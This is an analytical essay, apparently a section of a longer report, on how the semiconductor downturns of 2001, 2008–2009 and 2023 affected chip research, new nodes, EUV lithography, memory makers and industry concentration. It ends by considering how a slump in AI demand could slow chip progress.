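Either research would have to become more efficient or new nodes would have to come less often. Hutcheson feared that less frequent nodes would start a downward spiral. Slower progress would give people less reason to buy new electronics, chip sales would grow more slowly, and companies would have even less money for research. The research models described earlier leave out this feedback, which would make the effect of a slump larger and longer-lasting than a temporary fall in research spending would suggest.

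The 40% forecast was wrong. Chip companies spent 17.7% of their sales on research in 2023, and adding equipment makers' research would still leave the total far below 40%. Research spending grew more slowly than Hutcheson had projected, and the two-year cycle lasted nearly another decade. The cooperation that Hutcheson recommended may partly explain this. He estimated that research spending per node rose 33% a year before chipmakers began sharing work through consortia such as SEMATECH, and 12% a year afterwards.

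Larger wafers had repeatedly offset the rising cost of processing, and Intel expected to move from 300 to 450 millimetres with its 22-nanometre node, which it introduced in 2012. As of 2020, no chipmaker had made that move. Without it, Intel's cost of processing each square millimetre of silicon rose by 5% to 8% a year from 2002 to 2012, and faster after that. The weak returns that Hutcheson described are a plausible reason the move didn't happen, because equipment makers would have had to redesign most of their machines for the larger wafers. If they were the reason, the slump made silicon more expensive for years than it would otherwise have been, even though it had no clear effect on how quickly transistors shrank.

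## The 2008–2009 downturn

World chip sales fell by only 9% in 2009, but sales of chipmaking equipment fell by nearly half, and two large memory makers eventually went bankrupt. The slump began with a banking crisis that made it harder for households and companies to borrow. Intel and TSMC kept investing, and new nodes arrived on roughly the old schedule. The industry's two big hopes for the 2010s, EUV lithography and larger wafers, ran into serious problems, though a shortage of money probably contributed less than other causes.

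### A short, steep fall

Sales fell faster than the annual figure suggests. In January 2009, chip sales were $15.3 billion, 28.6% lower than a year earlier, according to *Semiconductor sales down 28.6 pct in January* (2009). IEEE Spectrum reported that the industry's trade association, in its mid-year forecast, still expected sales to fall 21% for the whole year. Sales then recovered quickly, and in December they were 29% higher than a year earlier, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010).

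Memory makers had been in trouble since 2007, when new factories flooded the market with DRAM. A one-gigabit DRAM chip sold for about $2 in mid-2008 and well under $1 by the end of the year, less than it cost many makers to produce. By late 2009 the price was back above $2. Partly because of the glut, total chip revenue fell in both 2008 and 2009. It had never before fallen two years in a row, according to domain-b's *Global semiconductor sales fell 10.5 in 2009* (2010).

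People kept buying electronics during the downturn. PC shipments rose by 3% in 2009 and phone shipments fell by 4%, according to TSMC's annual report (2010). Chip orders fell much further at the start of the year because device makers were using up their stocks, as they had in 2001.

But the 2008–2009 downturn was a credit crisis, which differs from a collapse in one sector's demand. Most chip buyers had put off purchases because they had lost income or couldn't borrow, so demand returned soon after the economy stabilised. Few had a surplus like that of the telephone companies in 2001, which had overbuilt and wouldn't have bought more even with cheaper loans.

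The two kinds of slump also hurt different firms. Suppliers suffer most when the sector they sell to stops buying, while firms that need to borrow are in the most danger when credit is scarce, whatever they make and however good their technology is.

Equipment makers' sales fell by 31% in 2008, according to Circuits Assembly, and by 46% in 2009. The combined fall of 63% was slightly worse than the 59% fall over 2001 and 2002. But in 2010 sales rose by 148% to $39.5 billion, which made up most of the loss (SEMI, 2011). Chipmakers had mainly cut spending on extra capacity. Gartner found that makers of logic chips reduced equipment spending by only 26% in 2009 because they concentrated on upgrading to the next node, according to SiliconIndia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*.

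### Intel and TSMC

Intel entered the slump with about $12 billion in cash. Its sales chief, Sean Maloney, said in *Intel's plan to ride out the recession* (Fortt, 2008) that Intel saved in good years so that it could invest in bad ones. In February 2009 Intel announced that it would spend $7 billion over two years on American factories for its 32-nanometre node.

The $7 billion Intel announced protected spending on its newest node, but the company's total capital spending still fell from $5.2 billion in 2008 to $4.5 billion in 2009, and it closed several older plants. Intel also protected its research spending, which fell by about 1%.

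TSMC began 2009 with a capital budget of $1.5 billion and had dismissed several hundred employees. Morris Chang, the chairman, offered them their jobs back and returned in June as chief executive, a post he had given up in 2005. TSMC raised its capital budget three times during the year, to $2.7 billion, according to the Taiwanese news service CENS. Its three main rivals planned to spend a combined $1.2 billion. The table uses figures that TSMC filed with American regulators.

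| NT$ billion | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 333 | 296 | 420 |
| Capital spending | 59 | 88 | 187 |
| Research | 21.5 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

TSMC's capital spending rose from US$1.9 billion in 2008 to US$2.7 billion in 2009 and US$5.9 billion in 2010. Design & Reuse's *Semiconductor R&D Spending Rises 7% Despite Weak Market* (2013) mentions a "small dip" in TSMC's research spending in 2009, the only one between 1998 and 2012. The dip seems to come from the exchange rate. Research spending was flat in Taiwan dollars, but the Taiwan dollar was worth about 4% less in US dollars than the year before.

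TSMC's sales had already begun to recover in the second quarter, before Chang returned as chief executive, although his expansion is sometimes described as a bet made in the depths of the crisis. The plan was still a risk, since TSMC expected revenue for the year to fall and nobody could be sure the recovery would last. On an earnings call in January 2010, Chang argued that spare capacity was a smaller danger than losing market share and customers' confidence (TSMC (2010)). He was right about demand. Even after more than doubling its capital spending in 2010, TSMC couldn't make as many chips as customers wanted, according to the Taipei Times (2010).

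TSMC also had steadier customers than rival chipmakers did. In 2009, its sales to companies without factories fell by only 1%, while its sales to chipmakers with their own factories fell by 38%. Those chipmakers presumably filled their own plants first, as they had in 2001. Chang expected them to stop building advanced factories and send more of their advanced manufacturing to TSMC.

### Whether new nodes came late

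The table gives the year of Intel's first product at each node (from Flamm) and the year TSMC began selling significant volumes of its nearest equivalent. TSMC skipped 32 nanometres and went straight to 28.

| Intel node | Intel | TSMC node | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2008 | 40 nm | 2009 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 28 nm | 2011 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 20 nm | 2014 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 16 nm | 2015 |

Intel's chip technology shows no delay during the downturn. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that Intel took an average of 1.9 years to shrink its smallest features by 30%, both from 1994 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2014. Intel's own figures, which Flamm treats with some suspicion, show the cost of a transistor falling by 14% to 16% a year from 2006 to 2012, only slightly more slowly than before.

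These dates could hide a small delay. Worldwide research by chip companies fell by about 10% in 2009, leaving it 16% below where 7% annual growth would have put it. If λ is 1, a gap of that size would delay progress by two months if it lasted one year, or by about five months if it took four years to close.

Intel's 10-nanometre processors should have followed its 14-nanometre ones in 2016, but when Flamm was writing they were not due until late 2019 at the earliest. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the delay. Research cuts in 2009 would have started to affect products at about the time of the 14-nanometre node, just before the delay, but Intel had hardly cut its research. By 2012 it was spending $10.1 billion a year on research, nearly twice as much as in 2009.

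Nvidia and AMD also went five years without moving their graphics processors to a new node, from the launch of 28-nanometre chips in 2011 until 2016. They skipped the 20-nanometre node, where chip designers complained that transistors were no longer getting cheaper. The cost of making chips without EUV lithography was a large part of the reason.

### The dispute over processor prices

Official American statistics seem to show that progress in processors nearly stopped after the downturn. The producer price index for processors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 26% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

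Byrne and his co-authors argued that the index had stopped working. It compared the price of each chip with the price of the same chip in the previous period, which was reasonable while Intel kept cutting the prices of older processors. Intel cut the price of every processor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year, but did so for only about a fifth of those it introduced after 2009. Buyers instead got better chips for the same money. One Intel processor cost $120 from its launch in 2011 until 2013, when Intel replaced it with a faster one that used less power and cost $117. An index that follows each chip separately misses that improvement.

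Byrne and his co-authors found that prices adjusted for measured performance fell 46% a year from 2004 to 2009 and 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, about as fast as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official index, now adjusts for quality too. Sawyer and So (2018) explain that the dispute guided this change in method.

However, the bureau's later data make 42% look far too high. A fall of 42% a year would mean that performance per dollar rose almost ninefold in the four years to 2013. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) reports average test scores for Intel processors listed at $200 to $299. The average rose only 3.2-fold between early 2009 and late 2019, or about 11% a year. These averages include older chips still on sale and come from a different test, but neither difference could plausibly explain so large a gap.

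Some of Byrne and his co-authors' own numbers also suggest a lower rate. The list prices of new processors fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, and performance rose by 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Combining the two gives a fall of about 31% a year in the price of a given performance:

0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69

The disputed figure still appears in research on AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites the 42% fall in prices and the 29% rise in performance as two separate trends that made computing cheaper. But the 42% already includes the rise in performance, so the paper counts it twice.

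If processor prices did begin to fall more slowly, the slump probably didn't start the slowdown. Declines in the official index and in the indexes based on technical features both slowed between 2004 and 2009, after clock speeds stopped rising. The slump may have made things worse for buyers by weakening AMD, Intel's only serious competitor. Intel's gross margin rose from 56% in 2009 to 65% in 2010, so its prices rose by about a quarter relative to its costs. Stronger demand and fuller factories account for some of that increase.

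### The delay to extreme ultraviolet lithography

In the early 2000s, Intel and other chipmakers expected to use EUV in production before the end of the decade. Samsung did so in 2018 and TSMC in 2019. Until then, chipmakers had to print their finest patterns using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. They split one pattern into two or more and printed each separately. The extra steps made wafers more expensive, so the delay mattered to buyers of graphics chips.

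Light with such a short wavelength is hard to make and easy to lose. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After 11 mirrors, about 2% is left:

0.7^11 ≈ 0.02

The machine therefore needs a very powerful light source. ASML's supplier, Cymer, made the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin each second. In 2011 and 2012 its sources produced roughly 10 watts, but factories needed about 250 watts to print wafers fast enough to be worthwhile.

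ASML's sales fell by 46% in 2009, to €1.6 billion, and it made a loss, but it cut research by only about 10%. If all of its projects shared that cut equally, the EUV programme lost five weeks' worth of work, a small part of its delay of about ten years. Sales reached record levels in 2010 and 2011, but the EUV light source was still far too weak.

Some evidence suggests that money helped. ASML bought Cymer in 2013 and raised its research spending by half that year, and its light sources reached 250 watts in 2017. Much of the improvement came from adding a laser pulse that flattens each drop before the main pulse hits it. More funding in 2005 might have led engineers to that method sooner. The 2009 cut seems too small and short to have made much difference.

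### Customers as investors in ASML

In 2012, ASML asked its largest customers to help pay for EUV and for machines for 450-millimetre wafers. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together agreed to buy 23% of the company for about €3.85 billion and to contribute another €1.38 billion to its research over five years.

Only the second sum paid for research, though reports often add the two together. ASML returned the money from the share sale to its other shareholders. The research contributions came to about €276 million a year, nearly half of what ASML had spent on research in 2011. That was a large increase, though much smaller than if both sums had paid for research.

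ASML had plenty of cash and had just had its best year, so the scheme wasn't a rescue. But developing the machines would cost billions, and only a handful of companies would ever buy them. If those customers delayed or changed their minds, ASML would bear the whole loss. Paying in advance gave the customers a reason to stay committed. It also spread the cost among rivals who would all benefit, since ASML could sell the resulting machines to anyone.

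The scheme supports Hutcheson's warning that equipment makers couldn't afford the next machines alone, but it also shows that chipmakers can pay for a supplier's technology directly when they badly need it. They need to be profitable to do so, as all three were in 2012.

### The abandoned move to 450-millimetre wafers

In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC set 2012 as the target for trial production on 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300-millimetre ones. In early 2013, Design & Reuse still expected the switch to the larger wafers later in the decade. But ASML stopped developing its 450-millimetre machines that November, and the rest of the industry soon gave up on them too.

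Money had more to do with this failure than with the delay to EUV. Making the machines larger was difficult, but it didn't depend on anything as uncertain as a new kind of light source. Equipment makers had little reason to pay for it. If one larger machine can do the work of two, chipmakers need fewer machines, so a supplier could spend billions on development and then sell less. Equipment makers had also waited years to earn back what they spent on 300-millimetre machines, because the 2001 slump had delayed chipmakers' switch to them. The second collapse in their sales, in 2009, must have made equipment makers even more cautious.

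The benefits of larger wafers were also shrinking, because lithography was becoming a larger part of the total cost. Many steps treat a whole wafer at once, so they cost less per chip on a larger wafer. But a lithography machine exposes one small area after another, so a wafer with 2.25 times the area takes about 2.25 times as long.

Rivalry between chipmakers was another reason the industry did not move to 450-millimetre wafers. Chiang Shang-yi, who led research at TSMC, later said that the company had turned against the change because it would favour Intel and Samsung, which were then much larger. The slump was only one of several reasons, though a richer equipment industry might have gone ahead anyway.

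### Companies that failed or gave up later

The slump's clearest lasting effect was on the number of companies making advanced chips. AMD had borrowed heavily to buy the graphics-chip company ATI in 2006 and could no longer afford its own factories. In March 2009 it moved them into a new company, GlobalFoundries. An investment firm owned by the government of Abu Dhabi became the new owner, putting $1.4 billion into the factories and paying AMD $700 million.

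This kept the factories open and their research going, with no apparent loss to the industry in 2009. But GlobalFoundries never earned enough from its newest nodes, and in 2018 it stopped work on its 7-nanometre node and left the most advanced chips to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. AMD moved its best processors to TSMC and became much more competitive. The separation ended up helping AMD, but chip designers had one fewer advanced foundry to choose from.

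Qimonda, a German company that made about a tenth of the world's DRAM, failed in January 2009 after talks about a rescue loan collapsed. It failed even though its technology was sound. It had recently developed a smaller memory cell with some of the wiring buried below the surface of the silicon, an approach that its rivals also came to use. After the failure, Elpida, a Japanese memory maker, acquired designs for graphics memory from Qimonda, and the Chinese company CXMT later used Qimonda's documents and patents to enter the DRAM business.

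Elpida survived the slump with help from the Japanese government, then filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion. DRAM prices had fallen again, and the yen's sharp rise since the financial crisis had made Elpida's Japanese factories expensive compared with those in South Korea. The slump had left the company with too little money to survive a second downturn. Micron bought it in 2013 and still makes advanced DRAM at its plant in Hiroshima.

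In 2011, the downturn's damage would have been hard to see, because chip sales were at a record, new nodes were arriving on time, and Elpida and GlobalFoundries were both still in business. By the end of 2013, three companies made nearly all of the world's DRAM, and the same three now make its HBM. They kept improving the technology, so the loss of two competitors did not obviously slow progress. But it may have made memory more expensive, because fewer companies were left to build factories before the AI boom.

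## The 2023 downturn

SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung's chip business lost more than $20 billion between them in 2023. Demand for phones, PCs and ordinary servers had slumped, while orders for AI chips were growing quickly. The memory makers cut production and most of them cut factory spending, but they kept investing in HBM. TSMC spent more on research and brought in its new nodes on time. Memory was scarce by 2026, probably in part because of the 2023 cuts.

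### A slump centred on memory

World chip sales fell 8.2% in 2023, from $574.1 billion to $526.8 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). The fall had begun in the second half of 2022. TechPowerUp reported that sales in the last quarter of that year were 14.7% lower than a year earlier. Sales were growing again by the end of 2023. Memory sales dropped from roughly $130 billion to $92.3 billion, which accounts for about four-fifths of the decline in total sales.

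Micron's prices for both DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, fell by a little over 20% in the autumn of 2022, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022). Customers were using up large stocks of memory, as they had in 2001 and 2009. Prices were still falling in the summer of 2023, though more slowly. In late September, Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) said that prices had bottomed out.

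The early AI boom may have made the slump in ordinary memory slightly worse. Data-centre operators were moving money from ordinary servers to expensive AI servers, and Micron expected total server shipments to fall in 2023 for the first time since 2016.

### What the memory makers cut

The table converts won at about 1,300 to the dollar. Samsung's capital spending includes its foundry.

| | Micron, year to August 2023 | SK Hynix, 2023 | Samsung's chip business, 2023 |
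|---|---|---|---|
| Change in revenue | −49% | −27% | – |
| Operating loss | $5.7 billion | 7.7 trillion won ($5.9 billion) | 14.9 trillion won ($11.4 billion) |
| Capital spending | $7.0 billion, down 41% | Plan to cut by more than half | 48.4 trillion won ($37 billion) |

Micron's revenue fell by $15.2 billion, but its production costs were about $17 billion in both years, according to Micron's *Form 8-K* (2023). Excluding write-downs of unsold stock, those costs fell by only about 5%. TSMC shipped 21% fewer wafers in 2023, yet its production costs rose by 8%, partly because it was starting up N3. The earlier estimates of how much revenue TSMC could lose depended on whether its costs would shrink with its sales. Judging by 2023, its costs would hardly shrink at all in the first year.

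Micron reduced the number of wafers it started by about 20%, and later by nearly 30% from the 2022 peak. It more than halved its planned spending on chipmaking equipment, though it spent more on construction. It nearly stopped buying back shares and borrowed $6.7 billion. These measures let it keep research spending at the previous year's level of $3.1 billion.

Although the annual figure doesn't show it, Micron spent 14% less on research in the last quarter of its fiscal year than in the same quarter a year earlier. It had suspended bonuses and planned to cut its workforce by about 10%, so some of the saving came from paying people less and some probably came from doing less research. A longer slump might have forced deeper cuts.

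SK Hynix invested 19 trillion won in 2022 and planned to spend less than half that in 2023. It reduced production of its cheaper chips but kept investing in EUV machines and DDR5, the newest type of ordinary DRAM, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade*. The company's sales of HBM3, the version of HBM then in production, grew more than fivefold in 2023, according to SK Hynix (2024).

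Samsung's chip business made a record loss, as NECN reported, but still spent heavily on factories. Samsung (2024) says that its memory spending went mainly on buildings at its Pyeongtaek site and on capacity for HBM, DDR5 and other advanced products. The company's research spending reached a record 7.6 trillion won in the last quarter of 2023, according to KED Global's *Samsung offers upbeat 2024 outlook on chip recovery*. That total includes research on phones and televisions, so chip research may not have risen. Profits from phones and displays kept Samsung as a whole profitable, much as PC processors had supported Intel's optical research in 2001.

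### TSMC, Intel and the equipment makers

TSMC's revenue fell by 8.7% in dollars in 2023, but it increased research spending by 12% in Taiwan dollars, according to TSMC (2024). It cut capital spending by 12%, with quarterly spending falling from $9.9 billion in the first quarter to $5.2 billion in the last. The company still had plenty of money. It kept an operating margin of 43%, raised its dividend and ended the year with more cash than debt. It slowed its factory building because it had spare capacity.

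Intel's revenue fell by about 14%, and it cut research spending by about 8%. TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) reports that Intel spent $16.0 billion on research after the cut. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2024) reports that research spending by American chip companies as a whole still rose by 0.9%. The other companies together must therefore have increased their spending by more than Intel cut.

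Equipment makers avoided a collapse like those of 2001 and 2009. Based on SEMI figures, Taiwan and South Korea together bought about $8.7 billion less equipment than in 2022, while China bought about $8.2 billion more. Chinese chipmakers were expanding with government support, so their orders didn't depend on the memory market. Without those orders, the slump would have put much more pressure on equipment makers' research budgets.

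### Whether new technology came late

TSMC's nodes arrived on schedule. The table uses the dates in TSMC's annual report for 2022, which the company wrote when the industry's sales had begun to fall but its own had not.

| Node | Expected volume production | Actual start |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | Second half of 2022 | Second half of 2022 |
| N3E, an improved N3 | Second half of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2023 |
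| N2 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |

The expected dates come from TSMC. Its *Operational Highlights* gives the start of N3E, and *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (Chang and Chao, 2025) gives the start of N2. TSMC also began developing A14 in 2023, during the slump. These dates show that a very profitable foundry can lose a tenth of its revenue and cut factory spending without delaying its next node. TSMC never cut research, however, so they can't show what a research cut would do.

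The clearest delay was at Micron, which said in December 2022 that it would introduce its 1-gamma generation of DRAM in 2025 instead of 2024. It also postponed its next generation of NAND. Micron said it made these changes because it was expanding production of the current DRAM generation more slowly and now expected long-term demand for memory to grow more slowly.

Memory makers have a reason to delay new technology in a glut that TSMC doesn't have. Micron's 1-beta DRAM, the generation before 1-gamma, packs in more than 35% more bits than its predecessor. If a memory maker moved all its production to 1-beta and kept the same number of wafers, its output would rise by about 35% while prices were already falling. To keep output level, it would have to start about a quarter fewer wafers:

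1 − 1 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 26%

Micron expected the whole industry to slow down in this way. However, SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* argues that moves to new memory nodes usually continue when demand weakens, which makes gluts worse. The node Micron delayed, 1-gamma, was also partly an attempt to catch up with its rivals. It was to be Micron's first DRAM made with EUV lithography, which Samsung and SK Hynix were already using, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron Delays EUV RAM to 2025, Lays Off 10% of Workforce*. The delay therefore set Micron back by about a year, but probably set back the best DRAM available to buyers by less.

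The downturn didn't delay Micron's HBM3E, the successor to HBM3, because it used the existing 1-beta manufacturing process. In September 2023, Micron planned to start volume production in early 2024, and in January 2024 SK Hynix was also about to start. These dates are a weaker test than TSMC's of whether progress depends on AI revenue, because the companies announced them after AI orders had started to rise.

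Samsung had more trouble. Daum's *Samsung's semiconductor slump sees it post worst profit in 15 years* reported that the company planned to be ready for mass production of HBM3E by the middle of 2024. But The Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump* reported that Samsung's HBM business disappointed in 2024 despite record spending on research and factories. A lack of money that year can't explain the disappointing results, but decisions made several years earlier might, since HBM takes a long time to develop.

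### Whether the cuts caused the later shortage

Syz Group's *The End of Cheap Memory*, an investor's commentary, traces the memory shortage of 2025–2026 to the collapse in demand and the production cuts of 2022 and 2023. Micron's account from September 2023 gives this some support. The company had moved idle machines to its newest nodes, which need more steps per wafer, so the same machines could handle fewer wafers. Micron expected to start far fewer wafers than in 2022 for the foreseeable future and warned that restoring capacity would take a long time. It also planned to cut equipment spending again in fiscal 2024.

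Other companies were cautious too. SK Hynix planned to keep any increase in its 2024 capital spending to a minimum. Samsung delayed construction of P5, a new plant at Pyeongtaek, and has since restarted it on a faster schedule.

The three companies also cut supply more than memory makers had in the previous big slump. DRAM output grew by 21% in 2009, even as some prices fell by as much as 75%, according to SemiAnalysis' *Q3 Earnings Ends With A Bang*. In 2023, Micron expected the industry's output of both DRAM and NAND to shrink. With so few makers left, each could be more confident that rivals wouldn't take the sales it gave up. The bankruptcies after 2008 may therefore have made the 2023 cuts deeper.

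But the production cuts alone didn't create the shortage. At the end of 2024, more than a year after prices had bottomed out, demand for ordinary memory was still weak and Chinese makers were selling it cheaply, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* says that prices should have fallen in 2025 and 2026, based on past cycles. They rose instead because data centres needed far more memory than anyone had planned for.

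A rough comparison of wafers suggests that HBM is the larger of the two causes. If Micron had a fifth of the world's DRAM capacity in 2022 and permanently lost 30% of it, the world would have lost 6% of its DRAM wafers. HBM now takes up between a fifth and a quarter of them, or three to four times as many. If Samsung and SK Hynix had lost capacity in the same proportion as Micron, the cuts would have removed more wafers than HBM did. But SemiAnalysis reported in late 2022 that those two companies were cutting much less than Micron, so the true figure is probably closer to 6%. The loss of memory would also be smaller than the loss of wafers, because newer nodes store more on each wafer.

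New factories wouldn't have helped much by 2025 either. Even before the deepest cuts, Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2022 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2022) said the company's planned American plants would meet its need for extra wafers only from the second half of the decade. More equipment in existing buildings could have come into use sooner.

Memory makers also stayed cautious after they returned to profit. They were investing in better technology and HBM rather than additional capacity, according to a TrendForce analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers have no plans to increase production despite crushing RAM shortages*. They may have feared another glut after their losses in 2023, but high prices are also a good reason not to hurry.

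The 2023 cuts therefore probably made the shortage start earlier and run deeper, though AI demand would probably have caused one anyway. The shortage hurt accelerator buyers by raising prices. Memory is a large part of an accelerator's cost, so a slump in memory investment can make computing more expensive a few years later, even if HBM and new nodes keep improving on schedule.

### How AI demand changed the outcome

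SK Hynix returned to an operating profit in the last quarter of 2023, after four quarters of losses. AI contributed to the recovery, but production cuts and shrinking inventories had also helped prices recover. AI was an obvious investment for memory makers even when money was scarce. Micron substantially raised its planned spending on HBM capacity while it was still losing more than $1 billion a quarter.

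The main limit of 2023 as a guide to an AI slump is that HBM's own rising sales protected it then, and an AI slump would take those sales away. NAND is a closer match for a technology whose own market fails. It recovered more slowly than DRAM, so SK Hynix concentrated on cutting NAND investment and costs, and Micron delayed its next generation of NAND. Neither company gave up on NAND, but NAND makers could expect phones, PCs and data centres to need more storage eventually. HBM has no comparable group of customers outside AI.

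## How an AI slump would differ from earlier downturns

Only three companies can make leading-edge chips now, down from about 25 soon after sales collapsed in 2001, and each new generation costs them far more. Some of the newest technology also has few buyers outside AI, and an AI slump could last much longer than the earlier troughs. Most, but not all, of these differences suggest that an AI slump would do more damage than the earlier downturns did.

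### Fewer companies at the leading edge

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) counts 25 companies (26 in one calculation) with leading-edge factories in 2002 and 2003, when 130 nanometres was the main advanced node. By the mid-2010s there were four, and GlobalFoundries then dropped out. Yole Group, a market research firm, names TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only remaining active competitors in advanced logic, meaning processors rather than memory. TSMC had 71% of the whole foundry market in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*.

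In 2001 and 2002, 25 companies were developing similar processes, so the industry could cut research by about a tenth and lose mostly duplicated work. Less of the work is duplicated today, so a dollar of research probably achieves more, but a cut of the same size would also do more harm. In the research model, λ, the exponent linking research to the pace of progress, may therefore be higher now than in 2001.

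A company with few rivals also risks less by slowing down. After GlobalFoundries stopped competing at the frontier, Communications of the ACM quoted Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who called it a "very valid question" whether less competition would mean less effort there. Paolo Gargini, who had led the industry's technology roadmap, thought two suppliers were enough and three were "great". Two are enough only if the second is good enough for customers to switch to.

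Chipmakers used to be able to pay for progress partly because their competitors were dropping out. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that the fixed costs of a leading-edge generation rose by 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, while the chip market grew by only about 5% a year. But as competitors left, the average remaining company's market share rose by about 14% a year, which more than made up the difference. TSMC can't repeat this because it already has 71% of the foundry market. Taking over the other 29% would raise its revenue by 41%, enough to cover less than three years of cost growth at 13%.

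### Whether competition speeds up innovation

Joseph Schumpeter argued that concentrated industries innovate more, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, examined the question for PC processors. In their model, Intel and AMD set prices and research spending each quarter, while buyers decide whether to upgrade. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004 and then removed AMD from it.

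Without AMD, Intel's processors would have improved 4.2% faster. Processors hardly wear out, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 replaced an older machine, so Intel would still have had to compete with the processors it had already sold. It would also have kept more of the profit from each improvement. Buyers would still have been worse off by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50% higher.

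The monopolist in the model spends about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice as much as Intel and AMD together, and gets only that extra 4.2%. Avoiding duplicated research therefore doesn't save it money. One likely reason is that a company that has fallen behind can learn from the leader, which makes its own research cheaper.

Goettler and Gordon also varied the size of the market and the share of buyers who were new to it. Shrinking the market reduces innovation by a monopolist, and reduces it more when there are two rivals. When the share of new buyers falls, a monopolist innovates more because it depends more on selling upgrades, while two rivals innovate less. An AI slump would probably bring both changes. Two rivals would then innovate less, but a monopolist could innovate either more or less.

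This is mildly reassuring about Nvidia, which would have to improve on the many used accelerators for sale. It applies less to TSMC, which sells manufacturing rather than a product that customers keep and upgrade. The simulations also compare settled markets, not a market in the middle of a shock. If buyers care enough about quality and little enough about price, the main result reverses and competition speeds up innovation. AI developers may have been such buyers during the boom.

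### The cost of each generation

The Semiconductor Industry Association put the cost of a factory for the next node at about $7 billion in 2017. *The Reordering To AI/HPC* (Bajarin, 2026) puts a new TSMC factory at roughly $30 billion. The cost of a leading-edge factory had risen 11% a year for 25 years, and at that rate it would have reached only about $18 billion. Either costs have started rising faster, the new factories are larger, or both.

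Developing a node costs less than building a factory for it. Hutcheson (2025) estimates in *The R&D Crisis redux* that the cost of the research needed to get a new logic node to its first product has been growing by nearly 30% per node. On that trend, 7A, a node planned for some time after A14, would cost just under $10 billion to develop. Hutcheson expects the cost to pass $8 billion even if the growth slows.

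Chip design is cheaper still, at least for simple chips. A shorter 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* put the fixed cost of a specialised leading-edge chip at about $80 million as of 2018, and $30 million on an older node. An accelerator like Blackwell must cost far more to design. Nvidia spends about $27 billion a year on research and releases a new generation roughly every year, but that money also pays for software, networking and later generations, so it is an upper limit on the cost of designing one generation.

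Revenue from a smaller market could easily pay for the research. Without AI data centres, TSMC would still earn about $27 billion in revenue a quarter, or $324 billion over the roughly three years between recent nodes. Research costing $10 billion per node would use about 3% of that.

Factories are a bigger problem, since each one would use another 9%. Bajarin says that factories running below 75–80% of capacity lose money. If AI orders fell 40%, full N3 factories would drop to about that level at AI's 2026 share of the node, and well below it at the share forecast for 2027. Newer nodes would be in more trouble because, by Bajarin's account, a node barely breaks even in its first two years and earns its best margins in its fourth and fifth. TSMC's older nodes could keep the company profitable, but it would have little reason to build more leading-edge factories.

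Rising research costs would matter more if budgets stopped growing permanently. Suppose a node takes three years to develop and each one needs 30% more research than the last. On a flat budget, the next node would take 3.9 years and the one after that 5.1. TSMC would introduce two new nodes in a decade instead of three.

### Whether falling demand could reverse the cycle

For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for still better processors. Thompson and Spanuth argue, much as Hutcheson warned in 2005, that this cycle can also run backwards:

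1. Chips improve more slowly.
2. People wait longer before replacing their computers, so sales grow more slowly.
3. Chipmakers have fewer sales over which to spread the rising cost of each generation.
4. They raise prices or delay the next generation, which slows improvement again.

There is some evidence for each step. By 2016 people were replacing PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Americans kept their phones for 31 months in 2018, up from 23 months in 2014. With the same number of owners, those changes reduce yearly sales by 20% to 33% for PCs and 26% for phones. Over a decade, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%. In 2016 the company lengthened its node cycle from two years to three and began spreading the cost of equipment over five years instead of four.

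Thompson and Spanuth think Intel was spreading its costs over more chips, but its engineering trouble with the 10-nanometre node is at least as good an explanation. They also seem to overstate how precisely they can measure the slowdown. They say performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in the early 2000s, but the official index they use shows prices falling by about 48% a year, which would nearly double performance per dollar annually. Their figure of 8% for 2008–2013 comes from the same disputed index.

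They expected specialised chips to make matters worse by drawing customers away from general-purpose processors. A specialised chip's advantage shrinks as ordinary processors catch up. In their model, when ordinary processors improve by 48% a year, a specialised chip that is twice as fast pays off only if buyers need about a million of them. At 8% a year, 81,000 are enough.

As predicted, users have moved to specialised chips such as AI accelerators. But TSMC makes these on the same leading-edge nodes as general-purpose chips, so customers who switch still help pay for the next node.

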